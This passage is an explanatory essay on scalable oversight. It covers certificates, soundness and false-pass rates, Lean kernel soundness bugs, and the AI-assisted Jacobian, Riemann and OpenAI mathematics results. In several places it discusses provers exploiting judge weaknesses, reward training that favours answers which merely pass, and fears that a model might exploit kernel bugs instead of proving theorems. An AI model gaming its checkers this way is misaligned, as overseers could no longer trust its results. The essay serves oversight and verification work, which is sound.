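# How a weaker judge can check a stronger AI's conclusions: checkable proofs and contested claims

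## What a weaker judge can and cannot check

Scalable oversight is the study of how people, or AI systems they already trust, can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes two definitions of the term. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues defined it as the problem of how to align AI systems during training when human oversight is limited. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues defined it as the supervision of systems that might outperform people "on most skills relevant to the task at hand". The newer definition covers supervisors who may not only have too little attention to give, as in the older one, but also be unable to tell a good answer from a bad one.

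The prover is the stronger system, which makes a claim and provides support for it. The judge is the person or smaller model that must accept or reject the claim, and that could not have reached it alone. How well the judge can decide depends heavily on what kind of support the prover can provide.

### Hard to find, easy to check

To write 8051 as a product of two smaller whole numbers, a person working by hand might try dividing it by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on through the primes, and would fail twenty-two times before 83 worked. Someone who is given the pair 83 and 97 only has to multiply them. The pair is a certificate, which is something that comes with a claim and lets a judge confirm it by a fixed procedure. The judge doesn't need to be good at factoring or to decide whether whoever found the factors is honest.

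The gap between finding factors and checking them becomes enormous with larger numbers. In 2020 a French and American team factored RSA-250, a 250-digit number from a public challenge. The work took 2,700 years of processor-core time, spread over tens of thousands of machines, according to Phys.org's *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020). On 19 September 2026 Stephen Weis factored a 270-digit number from the same series with the AI model Claude. His announcement, *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026), contains little more than the number and its two 135-digit factors. That is enough to check the result, because an ordinary computer can multiply the factors in an instant.

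A result in pure mathematics from July 2026 works the same way. A polynomial map takes a point, say the three numbers x, y and z, to a new point whose coordinates are polynomials in x, y and z. Its Jacobian determinant, computed from its partial derivatives, measures how the map stretches or squeezes space near each point. Wherever the determinant is not zero, the map can be reversed close to that point. The Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller posed as a question in 1939, says that if the determinant has the same nonzero value everywhere, a second polynomial map undoes the first across the whole space. Many people claimed proofs, including the well-known mathematicians Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner, but according to Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'*, each argument contained a subtle error.

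On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a counterexample that he had found with the company's model Claude Fable 5. Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, writes out the three coordinates of the map:

f₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

f₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

f₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

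The judge first computes the nine partial derivatives and expands their determinant. Every term containing x, y or z cancels, leaving −2, so the map meets the conjecture's condition. The judge then evaluates the map at (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2). It sends all three points to (−1/4, 0, 0). At (1, −3/2, 13/2), for instance, the last coordinate of the output is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. A map that sends different points to the same output has no inverse, because that output does not determine the input. This disproves the conjecture in three dimensions, and in every higher dimension too, since one can add coordinates that the map leaves unchanged. The two-dimensional case is still open.

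The map was harder to find than to check. The mathematician Terence Tao, in the blog post *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), called the verification "extremely quick" but thought it highly unlikely that brute force would have found the example. By his count, the determinant of a map of this degree could have 1,299 non-constant coefficients, all of which must be zero, while a general polynomial of degree seven in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust.

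Others confirmed the result almost at once. In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, dated 20 July, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) used Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify both parts of the check and the conclusion that no polynomial inverse exists. AI helped them write the formal proofs, but this doesn't weaken the result, because Isabelle checks each step regardless of who wrote it.

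Checking the counterexample did not require knowing how the model had found it. Arno van den Essen, who had worked on the conjecture since 1985, received it within hours and could not see where it had come from. Some weeks after it was accepted, *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (van den Essen, 2026) showed how to reach essentially the same map by hand, taking the simplest available option at each step.

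### Checking a proof and deciding a question

One counterexample can refute a general claim, but establishing the claim takes a proof. A proof can also serve as a certificate if its author writes it out in enough detail. The detailed form is a derivation, a sequence of steps from stated premises to a conclusion, with each step allowed by a fixed rule. Suppose line 1 reads "n is divisible by 4", line 2 reads "if n is divisible by 4, then n is even", and line 3 reads "n is even". A rule of logic lets us write "B" once we have "A" and "if A, then B". A program can check line 3 by comparing the text of the lines with the rule's pattern, without using the meaning of "even". A derivation with a million lines takes a million such comparisons, which a computer can do quickly. Many builders of proof software store the finished derivation for this reason, and Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the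 kernel?*, reports that they regard it as a certificate that a separate program can check.

Computers cannot settle mathematical questions in general, and mathematicians proved this before electronic computers existed. In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann posed the *Entscheidungsproblem*, German for "decision problem". They wanted a method that takes any formula of logic and, after finitely many steps, correctly answers whether it is valid, which is equivalent to whether it has a proof. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently showed that no such method exists for this logic or for any system of mathematics, such as arithmetic, that contains it.

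A computer can search for a proof by listing every possible derivation, shortest first, and checking each in turn. It will eventually find a proof if one exists. Otherwise the search runs forever, and an observer can never tell whether it is hopeless or just hasn't gone far enough. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rise and Fall of the Entscheidungsproblem*, Jack Copeland describes the same asymmetry for working mathematicians, for whom finding a proof brings certainty but failing to find one leaves the question open. The two-dimensional Jacobian conjecture is still open in this way. Gao notes that T. T. Moh verified it for maps of degree up to 100, and nobody knows whether it holds for degree 101 and beyond.

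Decision procedures do exist for restricted parts of mathematics. For logic built only from "and", "or", "not" and "if", a computer can try every combination of true and false. It matters more to a weak judge that mathematics offers checkable claims even without a general decision procedure, because the judge only has to check an answer that somebody else has supplied. Turing's mentor Max Newman saw the value of this early. In a letter to Turing from about 1940, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wrote that if formal logic was not about "finding proofs which can be checked on a machine", it was difficult to know what it was about.

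### How often a false claim gets through

Few checks are as good as multiplying two numbers, so we need a way to describe how good a check is. Computer scientists who study interactive proofs, in which a weak judge questions a powerful prover, use two properties. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) defines both. A method is complete if an honest prover convinces the judge of a correct answer. It is sound if no cheating prover can convince the judge of an incorrect one, except with small probability. For practical checks, completeness often means that an honest prover usually convinces the judge, rather than always. The false-pass rate is the chance that a check accepts a false claim, and a sound method keeps this rate low.

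A judge that accepted everything would be perfectly complete and quite useless. Some arithmetic shows why the false-pass rate deserves most of the attention. Imagine 1,000 claims of which 100 are true, so that before any check a judge should give each claim a 10% chance. Suppose true claims pass 95% of the time and false ones 1% of the time. Then 95 true claims and 9 false ones pass, and a claim that has passed is true with probability 95/104, about 91%. In the notation of Bayes' theorem, which gives the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

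P(true | pass) = (0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.01) ≈ 0.91

If the false-pass rate is instead 90%, with everything else unchanged, 95 true claims still pass, but so do 810 false ones. The probability that a passing claim is true is then 95/905, or about 10.5%, so the judge has learned almost nothing. Lower completeness does much less harm in this example. If only half of the true claims passed but the false-pass rate stayed at 1%, a pass would still raise the probability to about 85%, though the judge would reject the other half. An impressive argument is therefore weak evidence if a capable prover could have made an equally impressive one for a false claim.

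A check's false-pass rate also depends on who chooses the claims. In the 8051 example, a lazy judge might look only at the last digit of the product. If wrong answers come from careless arithmetic and their last digits are spread evenly, about 10% will pass. But a prover who knows the judge's habit can always offer a wrong answer that ends in 1, such as 73 × 117 = 8541, which raises the false-pass rate to 100%.

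Encryption software has had this problem. It often has to check whether a large number is prime, and it uses quick tests that have a small chance of error. *Prime and Prejudice* (Albrecht, Massimo and colleagues, 2018) examined what happens when a malicious party, rather than a random generator, picks the numbers. The widely used library OpenSSL advertised an error rate of 2⁻⁸⁰, less than one in a million billion billion, but the researchers constructed non-primes that its default test declared prime one time in sixteen. A thesis on the same subject, *An analysis of primality testing and its use in cryptographic applications*, describes non-primes that always pass the tests in several other libraries, including Apple's CommonCrypto.

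A useful bound on false passes therefore has to hold whatever the prover does. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, contrast their guarantee, which covers each false claim separately, with average accuracy, which researchers usually use to rate AI models that check other models. Averages can hide systematic failures that a prover can exploit, such as the tendency of language models acting as judges to favour longer answers. A prover can exploit these failures without intending to deceive. If developers train a model by rewarding whatever a judge approves, the training will favour answers that pass, including some that pass because of the judge's weaknesses.

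### Four kinds of claim

How much a judge can know about the false-pass rate depends on the claim. Factorisations, counterexamples and formal proofs come with certificates, so the rate is close to zero for them as long as the checking program works. AI systems have added to this group, which has included the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture since July 2026. But a derivation confirms only that a conclusion follows from its premises. A person still has to judge whether the premises are true and whether the formal version of the claim means what people think it means.

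Many questions, usually exam questions, have a known answer that can be withheld from the judge. An experimenter with the answer key can have a model argue for a wrong answer, see whether the judge accepts it, and repeat this over hundreds of questions. This measures the false-pass rate, which is how often the judge accepts a wrong answer, but only for those questions, those judges and a prover of that skill. A more skilled prover might raise the rate.

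Nobody knows yet whether a forecast is right, but it can be checked later. A judge who must decide today whether to believe a prediction of next year's inflation can at least look at how earlier predictions from the same source turned out. This works best when the source makes many forecasts that can be checked soon, because the outcome of a prediction about 2060 will come too late to help anyone decide in 2026.

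Contested claims are those on which informed people disagree and which no agreed procedure or observation would settle. Whether God exists is one. Which of two research proposals would do more to make AI safe may be another, at least at the time someone has to choose. Such a claim may still be true or false, but without an accepted way to tell which, nobody can count how often a judge passes false ones. Zhang and colleagues restrict their guarantee to statements that have a definite truth value and an effective way of determining it, which excludes most contested claims.

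The set of conclusions a weaker judge can check changes over time. The Jacobian conjecture went 87 years without a certificate showing it to be true or false, and then it had one short enough for a social media post. A contested conclusion can also rest on parts that a judge can check, such as a quotation, a sum, or the validity of an inference. Checking them is worthwhile, but the conclusion can be false even when all of these parts are correct.

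These differences matter in practice for scalable oversight because developers use judgements of a model's answers both to train it and to decide whether to rely on it. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that reads hundreds of pages of company records and lists the laws the company has broken. A human expert could check the list by reading everything, but that is too much work for a single training example. Their protocol reduces the work by asking for only a few human judgements, and it treats human judgement as a black box, using people's answers without access to how they reach them. The method applies to computations whose result stays the same when a small fraction of the answers are altered, so a few scattered human mistakes need not matter. But if people are wrong in the same direction on most of the questions, an efficient protocol will confirm the wrong result.

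*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists reliable oversight in the presence of systematic human error as an open problem. It also cautions that two common approaches, giving the weaker overseer more computing power and having capable systems debate each other, might not scale to superhuman systems. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found no documented case of a frontier AI laboratory using such oversight protocols in production. Most of the experimental evidence comes from questions with answers that researchers know but the judge doesn't, because researchers need those answers to score the judge. Anyone who relies on the same judge for contested claims assumes that its false-pass rate carries over, but contested claims have no answer key to test this against.

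## A false disproof and a true proof: Collatz and Riemann in Lean

A judge can rely on a formal proof only if the proof-checking program works correctly. In July 2026 two such programs accepted a false proof. In November mathematicians accepted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that no person had read, relying on repaired versions of both programs and some new checkers.

Both proofs used Lean, a programming language in which people write mathematical statements and proofs for a computer to check. Leonardo de Moura introduced it in 2013 while at Microsoft. Its users share a library of checked mathematics called Mathlib, which contains nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). Writing formal proofs used to be extremely slow. A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres,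 took about 20 work-years. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that its models had produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines of Lean, in 11 days. People can't read proofs nearly that fast, so they depend on the checking program much more than they used to.

### How the kernel checks a proof

Programming languages attach types to data, such as "whole number" or "text", and prevent functions from running on data of the wrong type. Lean uses the same mechanism for logic. A mathematical statement is a type, and a proof of it is an object of that type.

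In the earlier example about even numbers, let *a* be a proof that n is divisible by 4, and let *b* be a proof that if n is divisible by 4, then n is even. In Lean, *b* is a function that takes any proof that n is divisible by 4 and returns a proof that n is even. So *b* applied to *a* is a proof that n is even. To check this, Lean compares the type of input *b* requires with the type of *a* and finds that they match. If *a* were a proof that n is divisible by 3, the types would not match, and Lean would reject the proof. A long proof contains an enormous number of such applications, one inside another, and Lean checks each one the same way.

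Lean's kernel, which is small compared with the rest of the system, does this checking. People and AI models seldom write proofs in the detail the kernel needs. They write brief commands, for instance to simplify an equation, and a much larger program called the elaborator expands these into a complete proof object. The elaborator can contain mistakes, and users can replace parts of it with their own code. Neither should matter, because the kernel checks the finished proof object, however it was produced.

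So a judge can know that the theorem follows from the axioms without reading the proof. The judge still has to understand the statement, know which axioms the proof starts from, and trust the kernel. A longer proof takes more computing time to check, but the kernel is no more likely to accept a wrong step in it. A human referee may get tired, skip routine passages, or give a respected author the benefit of the doubt.

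But the kernel is still a program, and besides the simple step above, it must check whether new definitions are legitimate. The error was in the code for that check.

### The Collatz "disproof"

The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep applying one rule: halve the number if it is even, or multiply it by three and add one if it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture is nearly a century old, and extensive computer searches have found no exception.

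On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean file, made with AI assistance, that appeared to disprove the conjecture. The official kernel accepted it, and so did nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey had written in a different programming language, Rust, as a second check on Lean proofs.

Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of "False", Lean's statement of a contradiction. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the same trick would also have proved the Collatz conjecture true. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, de Moura (2026) traces the problem to the code for definitions in which a new data type refers to itself inside another type. The kernel could drop one component of such a definition before checking it, so a badly formed expression there went unexamined. Lean's developers had a fix ready one hour after Gopinathan's report.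 The mistake was in the program, since Lean's logic never permitted the step.

Nanoda failed for a different reason. It checked the component that the official kernel missed, but it left out another check. Kumar's file exploited this too, by putting an expression that the old nanoda would accept in the component that the official kernel didn't check. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda fault, and it was fixed a week before anyone reported the Lean one, so the disproof passed only an out-of-date copy of nanoda. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, suggested another explanation, that AI models had just become good enough to find faults like these.

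According to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, Kumar found the bug and used it "cheekily" in the launch of his company, which relies on a rival checker he co-wrote. Anyone who reviewed the file could see the cheat, and so could the AI model Claude. So this was not an AI system deceiving its users. But a checker should withstand deliberate attempts like this one, just as a primality test should withstand numbers picked by an adversary.

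### Is a second checker worth having?

Two days after Gopinathan's report, Lawrence Paulson, one of the creators of the rival proof assistant Isabelle, criticized Lean's practice of storing proof objects for second checkers. These objects take up a great deal of memory. Paulson compared keeping them to towing a spare car everywhere in case the first breaks down, only to find that the spare doesn't start either. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed.

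He also thought the stored objects had made the main kernel less safe. In his view, systems that keep them tend to build complicated features, such as self-referring definitions, into the kernel. Isabelle derives these features from a few basic axioms, which takes more work, but a mistake in the derivation then cannot produce a contradiction. Paulson did not claim that his own system was free of such bugs. He recommended two others with even better records, HOL Light and HOL4, to readers who care most about soundness.

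de Moura replied on 1 August that independent checking still worked, since the false proof had needed two distinct bugs in two programs. Users do have to keep both programs up to date. He could also report that a search for more bugs was under way. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI model specialised in cybersecurity to look for other programming mistakes in the official kernel, and it found several. The developers fixed them all, and nanoda caught every one.

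This answers part of Paulson's objection. There were now several errors that the official kernel would have missed but the second checker would have caught. However, people had found them by searching deliberately, and nobody had yet used them to pass off a false theorem. The search continued through August, and people also found faults in other Lean checkers and other proof assistants.

How much a second checker adds depends on how its faults relate to the first one's. If two kernels with unrelated faults each let through one false proof in a thousand, only one accidental error in a million should pass both. Multiplying the rates this way doesn't work if the kernels share a mistake. A third Lean kernel, lean4lean, had the same Collatz bug as the official one because its author had carried over that part of the official code. Nor does it work against a prover who knows both faults and can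 build one file that exploits both, as Kumar's did. Adding more checkers of the same kind can make this harder, but it doesn't put a firm limit on the chance that a false proof passes.

### Kernels with proofs of their own

Lean's developers wanted a checker that was mathematically proven never to accept a false statement. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recounts the effort. It became urgent because AI models had become very good at finding bugs, and some people feared that a model asked for a difficult proof might look for a bug in the kernel instead. Breitner had not seen any model try this without being asked.

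Others expect it to happen, partly because developers now train models by rewarding proofs that Lean accepts. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* describes a $256 bet between its two writers, who give their names as Max and Thomas. They bet on whether, within a year, a flawed AI-generated proof would pass Lean's strictest comparison tool and then survive 48 hours of scrutiny by experienced users. Max, who works in cybersecurity and formal methods, bet that one would. Thomas, who reviews Lean code for a living, expected more bugs but bet that the community would spot the cheat in time, because Lean gives users many ways to inspect a suspicious proof.

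On 30 July, Breitner began his first attempt, a checker that would justify each of its steps in a simpler logical system as it ran. He abandoned it after some weeks because the extra bookkeeping made it too slow. His second checker, con-leche, needs only one proof, which covers everything the program could accept. Claude wrote the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision.

The proof shows that every collection of definitions and theorems that con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, meaning an interpretation under which all the accepted statements are true. "False" is not true under any interpretation, so con-leche cannot accept a proof of it. Claude could not have completed the proof without fixing any mistake like the one behind the Collatz disproof. The added assurance does not slow checking down. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that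 con-leche executes about 30% fewer instructions than the official kernel and checks the whole of Mathlib in about 100 seconds.

The proof assumes that the set theory behind the model is consistent. Very few mathematicians doubt this, and some such assumption is unavoidable, since by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem a consistent set theory cannot prove its own consistency. The proof also assumes that the official kernel checked it correctly, which is somewhat circular. A bug in that kernel could in principle have let a bad proof of con-leche through, though the bad proof would have had to hit the bug by accident or design.

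The third concerns the software that turns con-leche into a running program. A correct method can give wrong results if the compiler translates it badly or if the runtime, the supporting code that handles memory and basic operations, has a fault. The security firm Trail of Bits had found an example in September. Ilunga (2026), in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, describes how a low-level Lean function for cutting up text misbehaved when given an extremely large position. He used this bug to make Lean display blue check marks beside a nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, short enough for a screenshot. The kernel's logic was not at fault.

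To guard against this, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and to prove that the translation follows the same checking method. The translation, con-ron, depends on Rust's compiler and runtime instead of Lean's, and the two are very unlikely to contain the same mistake. By mid-October Lean came with both verified kernels, plus nanoda and lean4lean. A single command runs them all, together with a version of the official kernel that stops when it detects corrupted memory.

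### Seventeen million lines

In 1859, Bernhard Riemann stated a hypothesis about the zeta function, which takes a complex number as input and encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which mathematicians call the trivial zeros. Riemann's hypothesis is that every other zero has real part ½, which puts them all on one vertical line in the complex plane. If the hypothesis is true, the number of primes below any large number stays as close as possible to its predicted value. Thousands of published results assume the hypothesis.

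Levent Alpöge, who had announced the Jacobian counterexample in July, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude and released the proof on 20 November 2026. The proof also covers the corresponding statement for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. He posted a four-page note and an archive of Lean code, but no paper. According to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026), the archive holds around 819,000 theorems and lemmas and no comments. Alpöge and Claude had drafted a version in prose, but it ran past 250,000 pages and he chose not to publish it.

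An early guide, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), breaks the argument into three stages. The first shows that certain sums over the primes stay below an upper bound throughout particular stretches of the number line, and that such stretches occur arbitrarily far out. The second shows that a zero to the right of Riemann's line would affect those sums in a way the bound rules out, so there is no such zero. The third uses a known symmetry of the functions, which pairs non-trivial zeros on the left of the line with zeros on the right, to show that there are none on the left either. Nearly all the difficulty is in the first stage, which draws on several advanced areas of number theory.

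Alpöge's employer, Anthropic, had gone public the day before, and people remarked on the timing. With an ordinary manuscript, suspicion about motives might have affected how much readers trusted the author as they read. Here they could start testing the code within hours, whatever they thought of him or Anthropic.

### Buzzard's four questions

They also had a list of what to test, which Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had published eight days earlier on his blog Xena. His post, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), explains how to interpret the claim that a computer has checked a proof and gives four questions to ask about Lean code, especially if an AI system wrote it.

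**Does the formal statement match the informal one?** Buzzard illustrates the danger of a mismatch with two lines of Lean that look like Fermat's Last Theorem. They state that for natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still compiles it, because a statement only has to be well formed to compile, and the kernel cannot check whether it is the statement its author intended.

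For the Riemann hypothesis, Mathlib already contained a formal statement. In symbols close to the original, it reads:

For every complex s, if ζ(s) = 0, s ≠ −2(n + 1) for every natural number n, and s ≠ 1, then Re(s) = ½.

The second condition excludes the trivial zeros. It uses n + 1 because n can be 0 and the first trivial zero is −2. The third condition excludes 1, where the zeta function has no finite value. A Lean function must return something for every input, so Mathlib's zeta function has a value at 1, but the Riemann hypothesis is not about that value.

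The statement also came from people with no stake in the proof. Loeffler and Stoll published their work on it in a journal (*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, 2025) more than a year before Alpöge needed it, so number theorists and Lean experts had already looked it over. Other famous problems lack this advantage. Buzzard mentions a formal version of the Hodge conjecture that needs over 10,000 lines of new code just to state the conjecture, and a judge would have to read those lines.

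**Does the code compile?** Finding out can require a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own computer ran out of memory, and he declined to say anything about the proof until the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores. Alpöge's archive was even larger, with 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, or modules, according to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled every module without error on the day of the release, as he records in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026). Dozens of other people soon did the same and obtained identical proof exports.

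**Does the code prove the stated theorem?** A dishonest or confused author could redefine a term somewhere in the 17 million lines so that the final theorem looks right but states something easier to prove. Lean's *Comparator* checks for this. The judge writes a short challenge file that relies only on Mathlib and states the theorems with their proofs left blank. Comparator then tests whether the submitted code proves exactly those statements, with every definition they rely on unchanged. It reads the proof from an exported data file that contains no runnable code, so a malicious program in the submission can't interfere. Comparator and a similar tool built into con-leche both confirmed all five of Alpöge's theorems.

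A proof can also assume what it should prove. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, and a gap left in the proof would appear in that list. Sutherland found only the three standard axioms. The first treats two statements as equal if each implies the other. The second, the axiom of choice, lets a proof select an element from any collection that isn't empty. The third lets a proof treat equivalent objects as one, much as ½ and 2/4 are the same fraction. Most of Mathlib uses all three.

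**Does the proof exploit a bug in the kernel?** After July nobody could wave this question away. The checkers gave these results on the original proof within two days:

| Kernel | How it differs from the others | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Official Lean kernel | The standard checker, written in C++ | Accepted all 175,187 modules |
| nanoda | Independent, written in Rust | Accepted the full export in 28 minutes |
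| lean4lean | Closely follows the official kernel | Accepted all modules, five of them after a rerun with a higher step limit |
| con-leche | Has a proof that it accepts nothing false | Accepted the full export in just over 3 minutes |
| con-ron | Verified translation of con-leche into Rust | Accepted the full export |

Older versions of con-leche and con-ron, which came with that month's release of Lean, had declined to process the export because they did not support one kind of definition in it. In the language of interactive proofs, this is a failure of completeness. Resolving it took some time and a newer version of the program, but it gave no reason to doubt the theorem.

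On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), answered yes to the first three of Buzzard's questions, reported that the proof was valid on the fourth, and declared "full confidence" in it. Maier quotes Sutherland telling *Scientific American* that the chance of anything fishy was "approximately zero". By then, a wrong proof could have passed only by exploiting a separate fault in each of several kernels or a fault they all shared. Two of those kernels have proofs of soundness. Some of Alpöge's code legitimately bypasses the elaborator's usual checks, which leaves the kernel as the only safeguard and makes it more important that several kernels agree.

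On the morning of 22 November, the official kernel and its hardened version were still checking the full export, and Comparator's final stage was unfinished. Buzzard had said he was waiting for that run. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of the same five theorems. It has about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, had already checked the first proof on his university's computers. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that on 26 November the short version passed the complete Comparator test after five hours, with all six kernels accepting it, including the hardened one. He could not use the usual protective sandbox on his computers, but Sutherland's runs inside one gave the same result.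 The theorems therefore had a second formal proof that had passed every check, regardless of how the slower runs on the original turned out.

### Correct, but not understood

When mathematicians accepted the proof, neither they nor Alpöge could explain it from beginning to end. Maier relates that Alpöge wrote in his note that he had yet to master large parts of the argument. He credited Claude with the decisive idea, which was to imitate in the whole numbers a technique that had worked for a simpler version of the problem.

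Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked three AI-assisted results from the same day by how "digested" they were. A proof about the equations of an idealised fluid ranked first because it had both a readable text and a Lean version. The Riemann proof ranked last, although by the kernels' test it was already as secure as any theorem in Mathlib.

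Once the hypothesis is known to be true, results that assumed it hold unconditionally, even if the people who proved them don't know why it is true. But a number theorist who wants to adapt the method to another problem needs to know which ideas are essential to the proof, and a list of accepted modules gives very little help with that. It also doesn't show a student how anyone might have thought of the argument.

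People immediately began trying to extract an explanation, mostly with AI models. By 22 November Rubinstein had a 265-page draft guide to the case of the zeta function, written with Claude, Codex and Gemini. It derives the hypothesis from one main inequality and two estimates that it proves from published theorems, then reduces the inequality to thirteen further statements in classical language. It does not prove any of the thirteen outright, and it takes some steps from the Lean code. A reader can follow the route but must still rely on the kernels for the hardest part. The much shorter Lean proof may make that part easier to study, and its authors also issued an edition of about 300,000 lines meant for people to read.

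On 20 November, the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft of another claimed proof of the same hypothesis. This was in a sense the reverse case, because Alessandro Masullo had written the draft without AI. Vakil had planned to release it a year later, and Brian Conrad, another mathematician, had been reading it for months. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, recounts that Vakil added a warning about eight hours after posting the draft. Several people had written to him about problems they had found in the argument with the help of different AI models.

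Masullo's draft was much harder to judge than Alpöge's archive, even though it was far shorter and its author could discuss every page. AI models greatly sped up the search for errors, and an expert can check a reported gap by reading that step and whatever it depends on. This works well for rejecting a proof. But if the models had found no errors, Vakil would have known only that several careful readers had missed any that existed, and someone would still have had to vouch for all 940 pages.

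## OpenAI's October 2026 theorems: when the checked statement is not the claim

Kevin Buzzard's two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0. The real theorem, as Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) states it, is that no positive integers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any n greater than 2. Leaving out "positive" does limited harm here because, as Buzzard notes on Xena, no proof of the false statement will compile. Anyone who tried to prove it would get stuck and look for the reason.

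Other slips are more dangerous. A prover could show in one line that Buzzard's version is false, and a judge who mistook that version for Fermat's theorem would believe that an AI system had refuted it. A slip can also make a statement too easy. Suppose the Lean version required a, b and c to be positive but also required n to be a multiple of 4. Fermat himself proved that case in the 17th century. A Lean proof of it would pass every kernel's check, and its author could name it "FermatsLastTheorem", because kernels don't check whether a name fits the statement.

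A reader who knows Lean would catch either mistake in the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem in seconds. Anthropic's proof is 13.4 million lines long, but the statement takes only one. Buzzard compiled the proof, ran Comparator on it, and reports in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that it checks out. How much a judge has to read depends on the length of the statement and the definitions behind it, not on the length of the proof.

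### Counting the October release

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers written by an unreleased model. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the papers cover 372 problems, or about two papers per problem. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) gives 372 as the number of groups into which OpenAI sorted the results, and adds that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. OpenAI therefore published results on fewer than one in ten of those problems.

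Buzzard says around 45% of the papers have Lean code, which would be about 325 papers. He also refers to 290 theorems with Lean code and doesn't explain how the two figures fit together. Both could be right if some theorems appear in more than one paper. If each theorem had its own paper, the share would be 40%, and his 45% would be slightly high.

For around 38 of the 290 theorems, or 13%, the Lean code does not state the main theorem of the paper. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in commutative algebra open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. Buzzard considers the corollary an impressive achievement in itself, but it is not the conjecture. A Mastodon user, theHigherGeometer (2026), believes that the code attached to a paper on the homotopy hypothesis, a problem in topology, also does not state the paper's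 main theorem.

OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered every main theorem. Buzzard's impression is that the company released what it had while some formal proofs were incomplete. But a judge could easily miss that a main theorem isn't covered. The Lean file for Lech's conjecture is in a folder of challenge files for Comparator, and a successful run on that file would confirm only the corollary, not the conjecture. Comparator protects a judge only if someone has compared the challenge file with the paper.

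The 38 main theorems may still be true, but they rest on written proofs alone, like the papers that have no Lean code. OpenAI withdrew three of those papers on 7 October, a day after the release, because of a sign error. Retraction Watch reports that the error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others had borrowed from it. OpenAI's notes had warned that results without a formal proof might contain errors (Chen 2026, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*).

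The papers with Lean code are not necessarily safe. A sign error in a step would have stopped a Lean proof from compiling, but when Buzzard wrote in November, nobody had systematically put his four questions to the release, though he expected the papers to pass. Avigad, Buzzard and five colleagues (2026), all mathematicians with long experience of writing formal proofs, found in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that many of the written and formal versions "diverge in subtle or significant ways" and that most of the written versions are impenetrable. The figure of 38 covers code that leaves out the main theorem altogether, which is easier to spot than a formal theorem with one extra condition.

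### Statements that run to thousands of lines

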